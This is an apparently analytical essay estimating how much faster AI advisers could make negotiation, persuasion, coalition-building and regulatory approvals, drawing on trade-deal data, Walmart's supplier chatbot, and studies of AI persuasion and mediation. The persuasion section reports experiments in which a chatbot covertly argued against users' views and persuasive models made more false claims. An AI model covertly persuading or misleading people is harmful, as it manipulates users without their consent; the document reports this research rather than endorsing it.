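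Under one test's settings, the model can end in either of two states: a strict one, where good applicants pay to strengthen their applications, or a moderate one, where the banks lose money on fakers. The banks' average payoff per applicant is 17 in the strict state and 9.5 in the moderate one. When banks and applicants adapted at the same rate, 30% of starting points led to the moderate state, which is worse for the banks. That share rose to 52% when the banks adapted five times faster.

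The model's equations suggest that this happens because fast banks respond to the applicants they have now. While many good applicants still have ordinary applications, strict banks lose business, so they relax their standards. Good applicants then have no reason to spend money on stronger applications, and the fakers keep faking. Slower banks give good applicants time to strengthen their applications, after which strictness no longer loses the banks business. An adviser that re-optimised its principal's terms every night might make the same mistake, although one with any foresight would notice the pattern and hold the terms steady.

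*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), by Zrnic and colleagues, is more favourable to speed. It models a single decision-maker facing people who learn as they go. If one side updates much faster than the other, it reacts to whatever the slow side has settled on, so the slow side in effect moves first. According to Couto and colleagues' summary, a decision-maker that updates faster lowers the risk for both sides. This depends on the setting. In one example, both sides do worse if the decision-maker moves first, but only when few of the people are qualified and the rest can disguise themselves a good deal.

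Couto and colleagues think the two results may differ because their model has many institutions and the earlier one has a single decision-maker. If so, speed may be safer for a principal that sets terms alone than for one that competes with many others. Both results come from simplified mathematical models, and neither is evidence about how real lenders fare.

### How long trade negotiations take

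Trade agreements give the best measurements of slow bargaining between institutions. Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, searched news archives for the dates of 88 regional agreements between 1988 and 2009. The average time from the announcement that talks would begin to the announcement of a deal was 28 months, with wide variation.

They then estimated what changes the chance that ongoing talks will conclude at any given moment. Their figures imply that doubling the number of countries lowers this chance by about 36%, and that the chance is half as high when the countries come from different regions. Talks between richer countries finished sooner, as did talks between countries more open to trade. The amount of trade between the partners made no measurable difference.

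Whether an agreement covered services as well as goods also had no measurable effect on how long the talks took. If drafting were the main source of delay, wider agreements should take longer, because they have more text to draft. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect, but it fits the view that the delay comes mainly from getting governments to agree.

Global trade rounds fit the same pattern. In 1947, 23 participants took six months to agree on cuts to 45,000 tariffs. The Uruguay Round, with 123 participants, lasted 91 months. The Doha Round, which began in 2001 with over 150 members, was still unfinished when Moser and Rose wrote. These are only a few cases, and later rounds also took on harder subjects.

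American agreements have been somewhat quicker to sign. Apollo's *It takes on average 18 months to sign a trade deal* charts data from Caroline Freund and Christine McDaniel of the Peterson Institute for International Economics. Measured from the launch of talks, the agreements took an average of 18 months to sign and 45 to implement. Individual deals took between 4 and 38 months to sign and between 18 and 102 to take effect. On average, more than half of the time came after signing.

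Freund and McDaniel also found that having a monarch as the partner cut negotiating time by about half (World Economic Forum, 2016). They found that agreements signed in an American presidential election year took about 40% less time than others, which they attributed to presidents wanting to finish what they had started. These estimates are rough because there were so few agreements. But a monarch has fewer people to consult and an election gives a president a reason to hurry, and neither has much to do with the quality of anyone's analysis.

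None of these figures separates thinking time from waiting time, so they can't be put straight into the formula. If an AI could do half of the 28 months' work almost instantly, the average would fall to 14 months; if it could do only a tenth, the average would fall to about 25 months. Descriptions of the work suggest a mixture of thinking and waiting. According to The Dispatch, an American news magazine, negotiators trade offers in a series of in-person talks, show draft terms to their bosses and to private interests at home, and slowly close one chapter after another. An AI adviser could prepare all the drafts overnight, but the bosses would still need time to read them.

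Negotiating time is also unevenly spread. Freund told gCaptain, a shipping news site, that "probably 20 percent of the agreement takes up 80 percent of the time". A fast adviser could clear the routine chapters quickly, but if Freund is right, most of the negotiating time would remain. The difficult fifth covers the issues on which one government has to give up something its own voters or industries care about.

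The averages also make the process look better than it is, because they cover only talks that succeeded. Konken (2021), in *Choosing not to conclude*, counted 35 trade agreements that the United States and Canada had signed and ratified since 1980, and another 31 that they had tried to negotiate.

Robert Volterra, an international lawyer, argues in PoliticsHome's *Negotiating trade deals doesn't have to take this long* that trade deals take as long as the parties want them to. His best example is the agreement between Britain and Japan, which took three months, and the new agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico took 13. States can copy existing treaties, and Volterra offers a one-sentence trade treaty under which Britain and an imaginary country would keep the rules they had before Brexit. He wrote while Britain and the European Union still had no deal, which he blamed on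 a lack of political will.

This is a fair objection to treating 28 months as fixed. But it doesn't help a fast adviser much, because the adviser can't create political will by thinking. Copying a treaty saves time because governments have already accepted the wording, which isn't true of a new draft, however good it is. Britain and Japan still needed three months, even though they could build on the agreement between the EU and Japan and had strong reasons to finish before Britain left the EU's trade arrangements.

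The adviser's speed might help most in deals like that one, because when both governments want to sign and answer each other within days, preparation takes up a larger share of the total time.

Rushing a negotiation can also postpone the work. The second Trump administration soon announced agreements with Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia and Vietnam, but *The NeverEnding Story*, a commentary from the Washington research centre CSIS, predicted that the administration's trade negotiations would continue "for a very long time".

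### Walmart's negotiating chatbot

Business contracts allow a more direct test, because companies already use software to negotiate them. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers and too few buyers to bargain with them all. In January 2021 its Canadian business began a three-month trial of a chatbot made by Pactum. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues describe the trial in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2022). DeWitt ran the project at Walmart, so this is an insider's account.

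The chatbot negotiated with suppliers of things that Walmart uses but doesn't sell, such as carts and fleet services. It asked for discounts or more time to pay. In return, it could offer a supplier 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before Walmart ended the contract. Previously, Walmart could end it immediately. Walmart's buyers had decided in advance which trades were acceptable, so the chatbot didn't need to consult them during the conversation.

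Walmart invited about 100 suppliers, and 89 took part. The chatbot reached agreement with 57 of them, or 64%; Walmart had hoped for 20%. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending covered and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days.

The average negotiation took 11 days. The article gives no reply times for the chatbot, but software that follows a prepared script can answer within seconds, so nearly all of the 11 days must have been the suppliers' time. A chatbot that ran a thousand times faster would have saved almost no time. A better-designed one might have saved a day or two, since some suppliers found the script wordy and it didn't always let them go back to an earlier step.

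In interviews after the trial, 83% of the suppliers interviewed called the system easy to use and said they valued the chance to make a counteroffer and to think at their own speed. The president of one bakery-equipment firm complained that in face-to-face talks "you do not always have the questions in advance". The interviews covered only suppliers who had reached a deal, and those who walked away may have felt differently. Still, suppliers who value time to think are unlikely to welcome an adviser that presses them for a quick answer.

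A small supplier with a routine contract has other work to do and answers when it gets round to it, so these 11 days are probably not strategic delay of the kind Cramton describes. The trial is therefore better evidence that people are slow to respond than that they wait in order to prove something.

Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* cites a Bloomberg report that the chatbot closed deals in days where people had needed weeks. Walmart did save this time, but on its own side of the exchange, where suppliers' messages no longer waited for a busy buyer.

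The larger gain came mainly from starting new negotiations rather than from speeding up existing ones. About 20% of Walmart's suppliers had standard terms that often nobody had negotiated, because a human buyer would have cost more than the improvement was worth. Any savings from the chatbot on those suppliers were therefore new. It can run 2,000 negotiations at once, so at 11 days each it could get through 20,000 suppliers in about 110 days. As Walmart extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa, the share of suppliers who agreed rose to 68% and the average saving to 3%.

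Pactum's own estimates are higher than the trial's 1.5%. Rand, speaking for the company in Fortune (2021), said that its software improved profitability by 2.8% to 6.8% on each supplier deal, and that the average Fortune 500 company had $240 million tied up in small contracts that nobody had time to renegotiate. Because these figures come from the vendor, the trial's result is a more cautious guide.

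Reaching all these suppliers didn't require fast thinking, either. The chatbot followed scripts and spent most of each negotiation waiting. Copies of a humanlike AI running at ordinary human speed could have done the same work, if they were cheap enough to leave 2,000 of them waiting at once.

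## Persuasion and coalition-building

Persuasion requires people to change their minds, which Walmart's suppliers didn't have to do to accept or refuse its terms. A single conversation can go no faster than the listener reads and answers. Persuading a million people also depends on getting their attention and on how soon they forget. Building a coalition can take even longer, because each member may wait to see who else joins.

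### One conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and in the average condition they left participants 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group.

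Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, and information about the listener added less than half a point. In a test of something like extra thought, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would persuade best. This added 2.3 points for two open-source models but only 0.6 for models that commercial developers had already refined.

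When models made more factual claims, they also made more false ones. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

A later experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), comes close to measuring the effect of speed itself. It compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight hours researching them, but the AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second.

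The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and message length. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The experiment limited speed and length together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, which probably explains much of the loss. So copies running at ordinary human speed, which would have been good enough for Walmart's contracts, would do somewhat worse at persuasion.

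Making an AI debater a thousand times faster would save less than a second per turn. At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, a person needs 74 seconds to read a 294-word reply. Someone debating a human spends most of each turn waiting for the reply, but an AI replies almost at once and then waits for the person.

Very quick answers can look worse to people. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people a chatbot to help with writing or advice tasks, and made every answer start after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The same model wrote all the answers. People rated the 2-second answers 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with about 6.1 for the slower ones. They also rated the 2-second answers less useful than the 9-second ones, though trust didn't differ. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43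 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

An adviser can easily wait nine seconds before it answers, so this limits it very little. The AI that beat the debaters answered almost instantly, so the result does not mean that pauses persuade people.

Many strategies need people to act as well as agree. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with an AI, averaging seven minutes, raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. Emphasising facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, although it still added 16 points. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised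 with the cause, so a campaign that needs action soon may do better talking to supporters than to opponents.

### A million conversations

A million nine-minute conversations take 150,000 hours, which is a 40-hour week for 3,750 canvassers. Enough copies of an AI could hold all the conversations at the same time and finish in nine minutes.

A faster AI needs fewer copies to talk to many people at once. Conversations in the 2025 experiments averaged seven turns, or one every 77 seconds. An AI that needs one second per reply could switch between 77 people, so about 13,000 copies could talk to a million, though each conversation would still take nine minutes.

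Holding so many conversations at once is valuable because persuasion fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the comparison with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the experts' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero.

If about 40% of a conversation's persuasive effect lasts a month, one conversation the day before an election has as much effect on the vote as two and a half conversations a month earlier. A human campaign has to start early because it can't talk to everyone in the last week, but an AI campaign could wait until then if voters were willing to talk to it and hadn't already voted by post.

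Getting voters to talk to an AI is harder than the experiments suggest. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with an AI during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland changed support for candidates more than video advertisements typically do. But the researchers assigned people to those conversations, and as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A real campaign has to get voters to choose a nine-minute conversation over other things they could be doing.

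Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for eight weeks. For some voters, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these then had one conversation openly about the policy.

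Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that these effects would shift the vote on a hypothetical ballot by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot, which could write its argument in seconds, had to wait for somebody to bring up money or work. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had seen any mention of basic income, and the number was growing by about 32 people a week. The researchers then put economic news and suggested topics on the home page, which brought the share to 60% by the end. Openings to discuss elections are also rare. Velez and colleagues note that in late September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting.

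Repetition didn't make up for this. People whose earlier conversations offered more natural openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further. The persuasive mentions were brief, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation, so many of them may not persuade as much as one full discussion. A series of full discussions might work better. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data for studying this from 770 Italian adults who discussed the same topic with an AI once a week for four weeks.

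An adviser might also try to build trust before persuading anyone. In Velez and colleagues' study, average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the four weeks before the covert persuasion began. This gain is small, and people who were paid to use the chatbot may have warmed to it for other reasons. Those who trusted it seemed to be persuaded more, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Covert persuasion didn't measurably reduce trust, but it made people slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it.

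Trust between institutions probably takes longer, because it depends on what each side does as well as what it says. A government that promises to deliver something in March can't prove in January that it will. An adviser can draft a small first promise that comes due early and that its principal is likely to keep, but the other side still has to see it kept.

### Five partners, five waits

Copies of the adviser help less with building a coalition, because the members' decisions depend on one another. Suppose a government wants five other countries to join an agreement. Country A will join regardless of what the others do. B will join only after at least one other country has, C only after two, D only after three and E only after four. Each country takes 11 days to answer.

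If the organiser asks the five one at a time and shows each the signatures so far, the agreement takes 55 days, however fast the adviser is. Writing to all five at once doesn't help if the letter asks only for a yes or no, because only A is ready to say yes on the first morning.

The organiser can instead ask all five countries at once to pledge to join if enough others do, with each country stating how many is enough. All the answers arrive after 11 days, and every condition is met because each country would have four partners. Using one round instead of five saves 44 days. It takes a well-drafted letter, which an ordinary diplomat could write.

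Conditional pledges can also start a coalition that would otherwise never form. If A, too, wants one other country to join first, nobody will sign, however long the organiser waits, but all five will still join if they can make conditional pledges.

Eleven days is optimistic, though, because the organiser now has to wait for the slowest reply. If the waits are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of 11 days, the last of five replies arrives after 25 days on average, which is still less than half of the 55 days.

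A single refusal can also do a lot of damage. E needs four partners and D needs three, so if C refuses, E drops out, then D does, and only A and B remain. But if the organiser asks all the countries at once and replies take 11 days, the organiser learns of C's refusal on day 11, rather than on day 33 as when asking them in turn.

American states that join the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the members together hold 270 votes, enough to decide the presidency. Maryland joined first, in 2007, and by 2024 the members had 209 votes. States could join without waiting for one another, but each had to get the bill through its own legislature.

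Partners may also refuse to make conditional pledges. A pledge reveals how little a country would settle for, so a country hoping for concessions may prefer to stay silent. Conditional pledges also work best when the text of the agreement is already final. If each new member wants changes, earlier members have to approve them, which again requires repeated rounds of talks.

Coalition governments have this problem, because the parties must agree on a programme as well as on who takes part. After the British election of May 2010, two parties, with one relationship to settle, reached a deal in five days. Belgium voted a month later, and its new government of six parties, with 15 relationships to settle, took office 541 days after the election.

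Political scientists link such delays to the number of parties, the distance between their policies, and uncertainty about what other parties will accept, which tends to be greatest just after an election. An adviser could reduce this uncertainty by working out which programmes each party might accept. It could also draft a full agreement for every plausible combination of parties before the votes are counted.

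The Dutch election of March 2021 suggests that drafting a coalition agreement faster wouldn't always help much. The new government took office 299 days after the election, with the same four parties as the one before. They had governed together since 2017 and must have known one another's policies well, but they took more than six months to agree to negotiate as a group of four. A draft finished the morning after the election would have had to wait for that decision.

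### Does AI mediation save rounds?

An AI can also work for a whole group instead of one member. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a 2024 system, looks for statements that people with different views can all support. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each member writes an opinion. The system drafts a set of group statements, predicts how each member would rank them and shows the group the most promising ones. The members rank these and criticise the winner, which the system then revises.

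Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The machine also produced a draft in seconds, while a mediator needed several minutes. But each question still took about 15 minutes, because people had to write, rank and criticise. If a human mediator needed five minutes for each of the two drafts, the discussion would take about 25 minutes, so the machine would save ten. A faster machine would save only a few more seconds. Dropping the second round would save more time, but the revised statements won more approval than the first ones.

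Better discussion can also save time by making a second meeting less likely. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person had some information that the others lacked. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement, without being told which candidate was best. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the groups with AI and 32.6% of those without it.

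The groups exchanged about as many messages as before and replied to one another no faster, so the AI improved the result of each meeting rather than shortening it. If every unsuccessful group met again until it succeeded, with the same chance of success each time, groups without AI would need an average of 3.1 meetings and groups with AI would need 1.8. Real groups would save less, since a group that agrees on the wrong person doesn't know it needs another meeting.

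Other experiments are less encouraging. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found that groups with an AI facilitator shared about three more facts than groups without one, but according to Córdova and colleagues the facilitator didn't reliably improve the groups' decisions. In Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, groups of three divided real money between charities after five minutes of discussion. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. In the larger of the two experiments, people sent an average of 14 messages with a facilitator and 15 without.

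Most groups agreed closely anyway, which left little room for improvement, and no group could finish early because the time was fixed at five minutes. Participants preferred having the AI, even though it changed some decisions. One charity's share fell by 5.5 percentage points, and the transcripts suggest that facilitators sometimes gave unusual proposals extra weight by repeating them. A coalition partner who noticed this might reasonably ask for a different mediator, and agreeing on one would take another round.

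None of these experiments involved institutions, and their participants could decide on the spot. Tessler and colleagues mention a 20-year American public consultation on how to allocate kidneys for transplant. A mediator that saves ten minutes per discussion would shorten such a consultation only slightly unless it also helped the parties settle their disagreements in fewer rounds.

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) argue in *Habermolt* that even with an AI mediator, human attention limits participation, because people have to keep reading, writing and coming back. On their platform, AI agents take part on behalf of absent users, who can correct them later. This removes most of the waiting, but the agents' opinions are too similar. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent first interviewed its user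 about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents this similar could form a coalition very quickly, but it might fall apart when users read what their agents had agreed to.

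## Approvals and government decisions

After a coalition agrees on a policy, it usually still needs an official decision, such as a law, regulation or permit, before anything changes. Officials can be slow for the same reasons as other counterparts, but they are also legally required to hear from certain people and wait for set periods, so some of the delay is deliberate.

### Six stages of a decision

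Suppose a company wants to run a power line across federal land in the United States. The company and the agency that manages the land first draft the application and an environmental study. The file then sits in a queue until an official has time for it. The agency has to publish its plans and give people time to comment, and then its staff deliberate. Other bodies, such as a second federal agency or a state regulator, may be able to veto the project. Finally, opponents can challenge the decision in court.

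| Stage | Would a faster adviser outside help? | Would faster thinking inside the office help? | What could a change of law do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Yes, with the applicant's papers | Yes | Require less text |
| Queueing | Hardly | Yes, often a great deal | Exempt simple cases |
| Legal notice | No | No | Shorten or drop it |
| Deliberation | A little, through a clearer file | Yes, apart from fixed meetings | Set deadlines |
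| Veto points | A little, by meeting objections early | Only if every office speeds up | Remove some of them |
| Court challenge | A little, by removing errors | A little, for the same reason | Limit who can sue, and when |

An adviser outside the government saves the most time on drafting. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that an AI system called AutoIND cut the time needed to write first drafts of the applications that companies file before testing a new drug on people by about 97%. But after filing, a company normally has to wait 30 days while the American drug regulator decides whether to object, no matter how quickly the application was drafted.

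Faster thinking inside the office can save much more time, because it shortens the queue as well as the work. If files arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, an office that can handle μ files a month and receives λ takes an average of 1/(μ − λ) months to decide each one, including the wait. An office that can handle 10 and receives 9 averages a month. If AI doubled its capacity to 20, the average would fall to less than three days, which is 11 times faster. But advisers that help applicants write faster can make all of them wait longer by increasing the number of applications. If applications rose from 9 a month to 19, the faster office would again take a month on average.

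An outside adviser can do little about the later stages except prepare for them. It can answer the second agency's likely objections in the first draft and remove mistakes that would give opponents grounds to sue, but it can't get a judge to schedule a hearing sooner.

### Why governments wait on purpose

Advance notice of a decision gives people time to find out that it affects them. Under a 1946 law, American agencies must let interested people comment on a proposed regulation, and must consider those comments. The comments also catch mistakes. *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) cites a survey of 52 government offices by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Almost all the offices said that comments had led to at least some substantive change in their final rules.

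Some waiting periods give others time to refuse consent. National parliaments in the European Union have eight weeks to object that a proposed law deals with something the member states should handle themselves. Delay can also protect a minority from a hasty majority. Britain's House of Lords can't stop most bills that the elected House of Commons insists on, but it can delay them for about a year, which gives opponents time to change people's minds.

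Faster thinking would reduce the need for some of these waits more than others. If AI could find the errors in a rule overnight, governments would have less reason to give outsiders two months to find them. Notice periods are harder to shorten, because the owner of a fishing boat still has to hear about a harbour plan and read it after work. An AI that watched for such plans and explained them might let the owner respond within a week, but everyone affected would need one, and a legislature would still have to change the notice period.

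Sometimes a wait has little effect on the outcome. On 25 February 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees environmental reviews, issued an interim final rule rescinding its government-wide regulations on them. An agency can issue such a rule before it has considered comments. The council's final version, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), came out 317 days later, on 8 January 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it made no changes to the interim rule, because no comment had altered the council's view that it lacked the authority to bind other agencies. AI could have helped the council read and answer the comments sooner, but this would have made little practical difference because the interim rule had been in force since April 2025.

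### How long three processes take

American agencies must write an environmental impact statement, the most thorough kind of environmental review, for actions likely to affect the environment significantly. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 of them. The median statement finished in 2024 had taken 2.2 years, compared with 3.6 years for those finished in 2019. Agencies completed 542 of the 1,903 within two years, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years each.

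Nobody knows how much of this time is spent on drafting. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020) measured the time from the first notice to the draft, the final statement and the decision, but those dates don't separate time spent writing from time spent waiting. Agencies also haven't consistently recorded when they stopped work on a statement. Zapatka and Landau say in *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) that poor data has prevented researchers from working out which parts of the process cause delay.

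Agencies had to wait at least 30 days after the final environmental impact statement before deciding, but the median gap was 2.8 months. The Council on Environmental Quality concluded that something other than its own rules was causing the extra delay. The environmental analysis was already complete, and writing up the decision is a much smaller job than preparing the statement, so most of the gap was probably deliberation, queueing or waiting for somebody else.

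Doing part of a review in advance seems to save time. An agency can first review a whole programme or region and then write a shorter, "tiered" review for each site. Zapatka and Landau found that the median tiered statement took less time than the median ordinary one, though they didn't count the time spent on the broad review. Only 161 of the 1,326 fuller reviews of low-carbon energy, about 12%, were broad or tiered. A fast adviser inside an agency could prepare many more broad reviews before any company applied.

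An adviser outside the agency can look for a way to avoid the full review. About 91% of the roughly 32,000 energy reviews in Zapatka and Landau's data were categorical exclusions. These are light checks, taking days or weeks, for types of action that don't normally harm the environment much. A smaller site might qualify for one and save two years, more than faster drafting could save on the larger site. However, the law bars agencies from splitting one big project into small pieces to avoid a full review.

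Even an instant review might not get the power line built much sooner. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends environmental regulation, argues that reviews are rarely the main cause of delay over a project's whole life. Zapatka and Landau also point to financing, staffing and supply chains.

Pressure from above doesn't always speed up approvals. The US Army Corps of Engineers approves mitigation banks, which restore wetlands and sell credits to developers who damage wetlands elsewhere. The Corps set a performance target in 2020 and issued memos on timeliness in 2023 and 2024. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *The Time it Takes for Restoration* (2026) found that approval times were still fairly steady. The median federal processing time had fallen by 12 days since the Center's previous report and was close to the 225-day target, but the average remained well above the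 target.

The best overall figure for how long federal regulations take comes from 2009, when the GAO examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Rulemaking is still slow enough that policy can change before a rule is finished. A 2025 presidential order scrapped a $200 million threshold for classing rules as significant, but according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The week in regulations* (2026), rules that used it were still coming out in 2026.

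The legal waits make up only a small part of those four years. Agencies normally allow 60 days for comments on a significant rule. The White House's regulatory office usually has up to 90 days to review the rule before the agency proposes it, and up to 90 more before it becomes final. Together these waits take up to 240 days, about a sixth of the four years. Research, drafting, queueing and argument take up the rest, in unknown proportions. Faster thinking inside an agency could therefore, in principle, save a lot of time. An outside adviser can supply research and suggested text, but it can't make the staff use them.

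Even a short document that the president wants can be late. A December 2025 order from President Trump gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to complete three tasks on state AI laws, including Federal Trade Commission guidance on consumer protection law. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported on 24 April that the agencies had neither completed nor publicly announced any of them. An AI could draft such guidance in minutes, so the delay probably came from something other than drafting.

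In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers then have to agree on the text. Most laws in the 2014–2019 parliament passed at the first reading, on average about a year and a half after they were proposed. The treaties limit the time for later readings but not for the first, so politicians can take as long as they like over it.

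The EU's AI Act took just over three years to go from proposal to signature. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the presidents of the European Parliament and the Council signed it in June 2024. The last six months included legal checks, translation into the EU's 24 languages and formal votes. AI could speed up the legal checks and translation. The 32 months before the deal went mostly to political negotiation. ChatGPT came out during that time, in November 2022, and lawmakers then added rules for general-purpose models. If the Act had been signed in 2022, it would have needed amending almost at once.

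### Promised and measured savings

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

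If the department met its 30-day target, the legal waits would become the main limit. The usual 240 days for comments and White House reviews would bring the total to about nine months, provided that the staff could answer the comments instantly. That would be about five times faster than the four-year average. But nobody has yet shown that the department can meet the target with a rule that survives.

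At the demonstration, the presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation, but one employee recalled that the document it produced seemed to lack the legal text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. Zerzan set a lower standard than his critics, saying, "We want good enough." By then the department had also used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

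Courts can strike down a rule that an agency has not properly justified, so work that is merely good enough may not survive a legal challenge. Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* cites warnings from former federal officials that courts may overturn rules for reasons connected with the use of AI. Suppose AI saves six months on a four-year rule, and a defeat in court means spending another four years on a replacement. If AI drafting also raises the chance of defeat by 12.5 percentage points, the expected saving is zero.

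AI may also make it easier to change the procedure. In April 2026 the department issued a rule that set new procedures for its own rulemaking, guidance and enforcement (*Recent Rulemakings Reviewed*, Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026). A department that can rewrite its own procedures can remove some of its internal waits, but not the waits that Congress or the White House imposes.

The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write new laws and suggest changes to old ones. Officials expected this to make lawmaking 70% faster. That forecast is more plausible there than in the United States or the European Union, because the country's rulers and cabinet make the law and its national council can advise on bills but not block them. Since so few people can block a bill, drafting probably takes up a larger share of the time needed to pass it.

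The British government has measured a narrower use of AI with its Consult tool, which sorts public responses to consultations into themes. Officials first used it on a live consultation in 2025, when it sorted more than 2,000 responses to Scottish proposals on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. It later sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. This still saved time, although the checking took about 11 times as long as the sorting. The government's larger claim, that the tool could save 75,000 days of work a year, is again a projection.

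American agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also use or test AI on public comments. Sorting comments with AI shortens deliberation but not the comment period. The agency must still decide what to do about the objections the software finds.

The number of new federal regulations had not surged by spring 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute counted 3,248 final regulations in 2024 and 2,441 in 2025, and the pace early in 2026 implied 2,662 for the year. These counts are weak evidence about the effect of AI drafting, because a new administration had changed the government's priorities and most rules begun with AI would not yet be final.

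### What happened when software firms drafted faster

Software firms provide better measurements of what happens when drafting speeds up but people still have to approve the result. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar programmers from a year earlier.

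The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product. Programmers who used every generation of tools, up to agents that work on their own, produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 180% more changes and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, even though the number of new apps had grown overall.

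Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows is 0.25, which means that extra drafts make up for very little missing review. A simple version of their model shows how little. Let *X* be the quantity of drafts and *H* the human work at the next stage, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight:

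*Y* = (½*X*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3).

Doubling the drafts raises finished output *Y* by 21%, and unlimited drafts raise it by only 26%. Doubling both inputs doubles the output. The equal weights are only an illustration, but any weights put a ceiling on the gain from adding drafts alone.

The company that He and colleagues studied kept its output rising partly by reviewing less thoroughly. The share of changes on which a person wrote any comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about 50%. Changes that did get a proper human review took longer. The slowest tenth of these took more than 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, and more than about 73 hours in 2026. The average reviewer's capacity for careful work had hardly grown, so the company let more changes through without careful review.

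This did not cause an obvious drop in quality. Programmers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and a bug fix was no more likely than a new feature to follow an AI-written change. These checks would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody understands anymore. Still, they suggest that the company had been reviewing some changes more carefully than it needed to, and the same could be true of some government paperwork.

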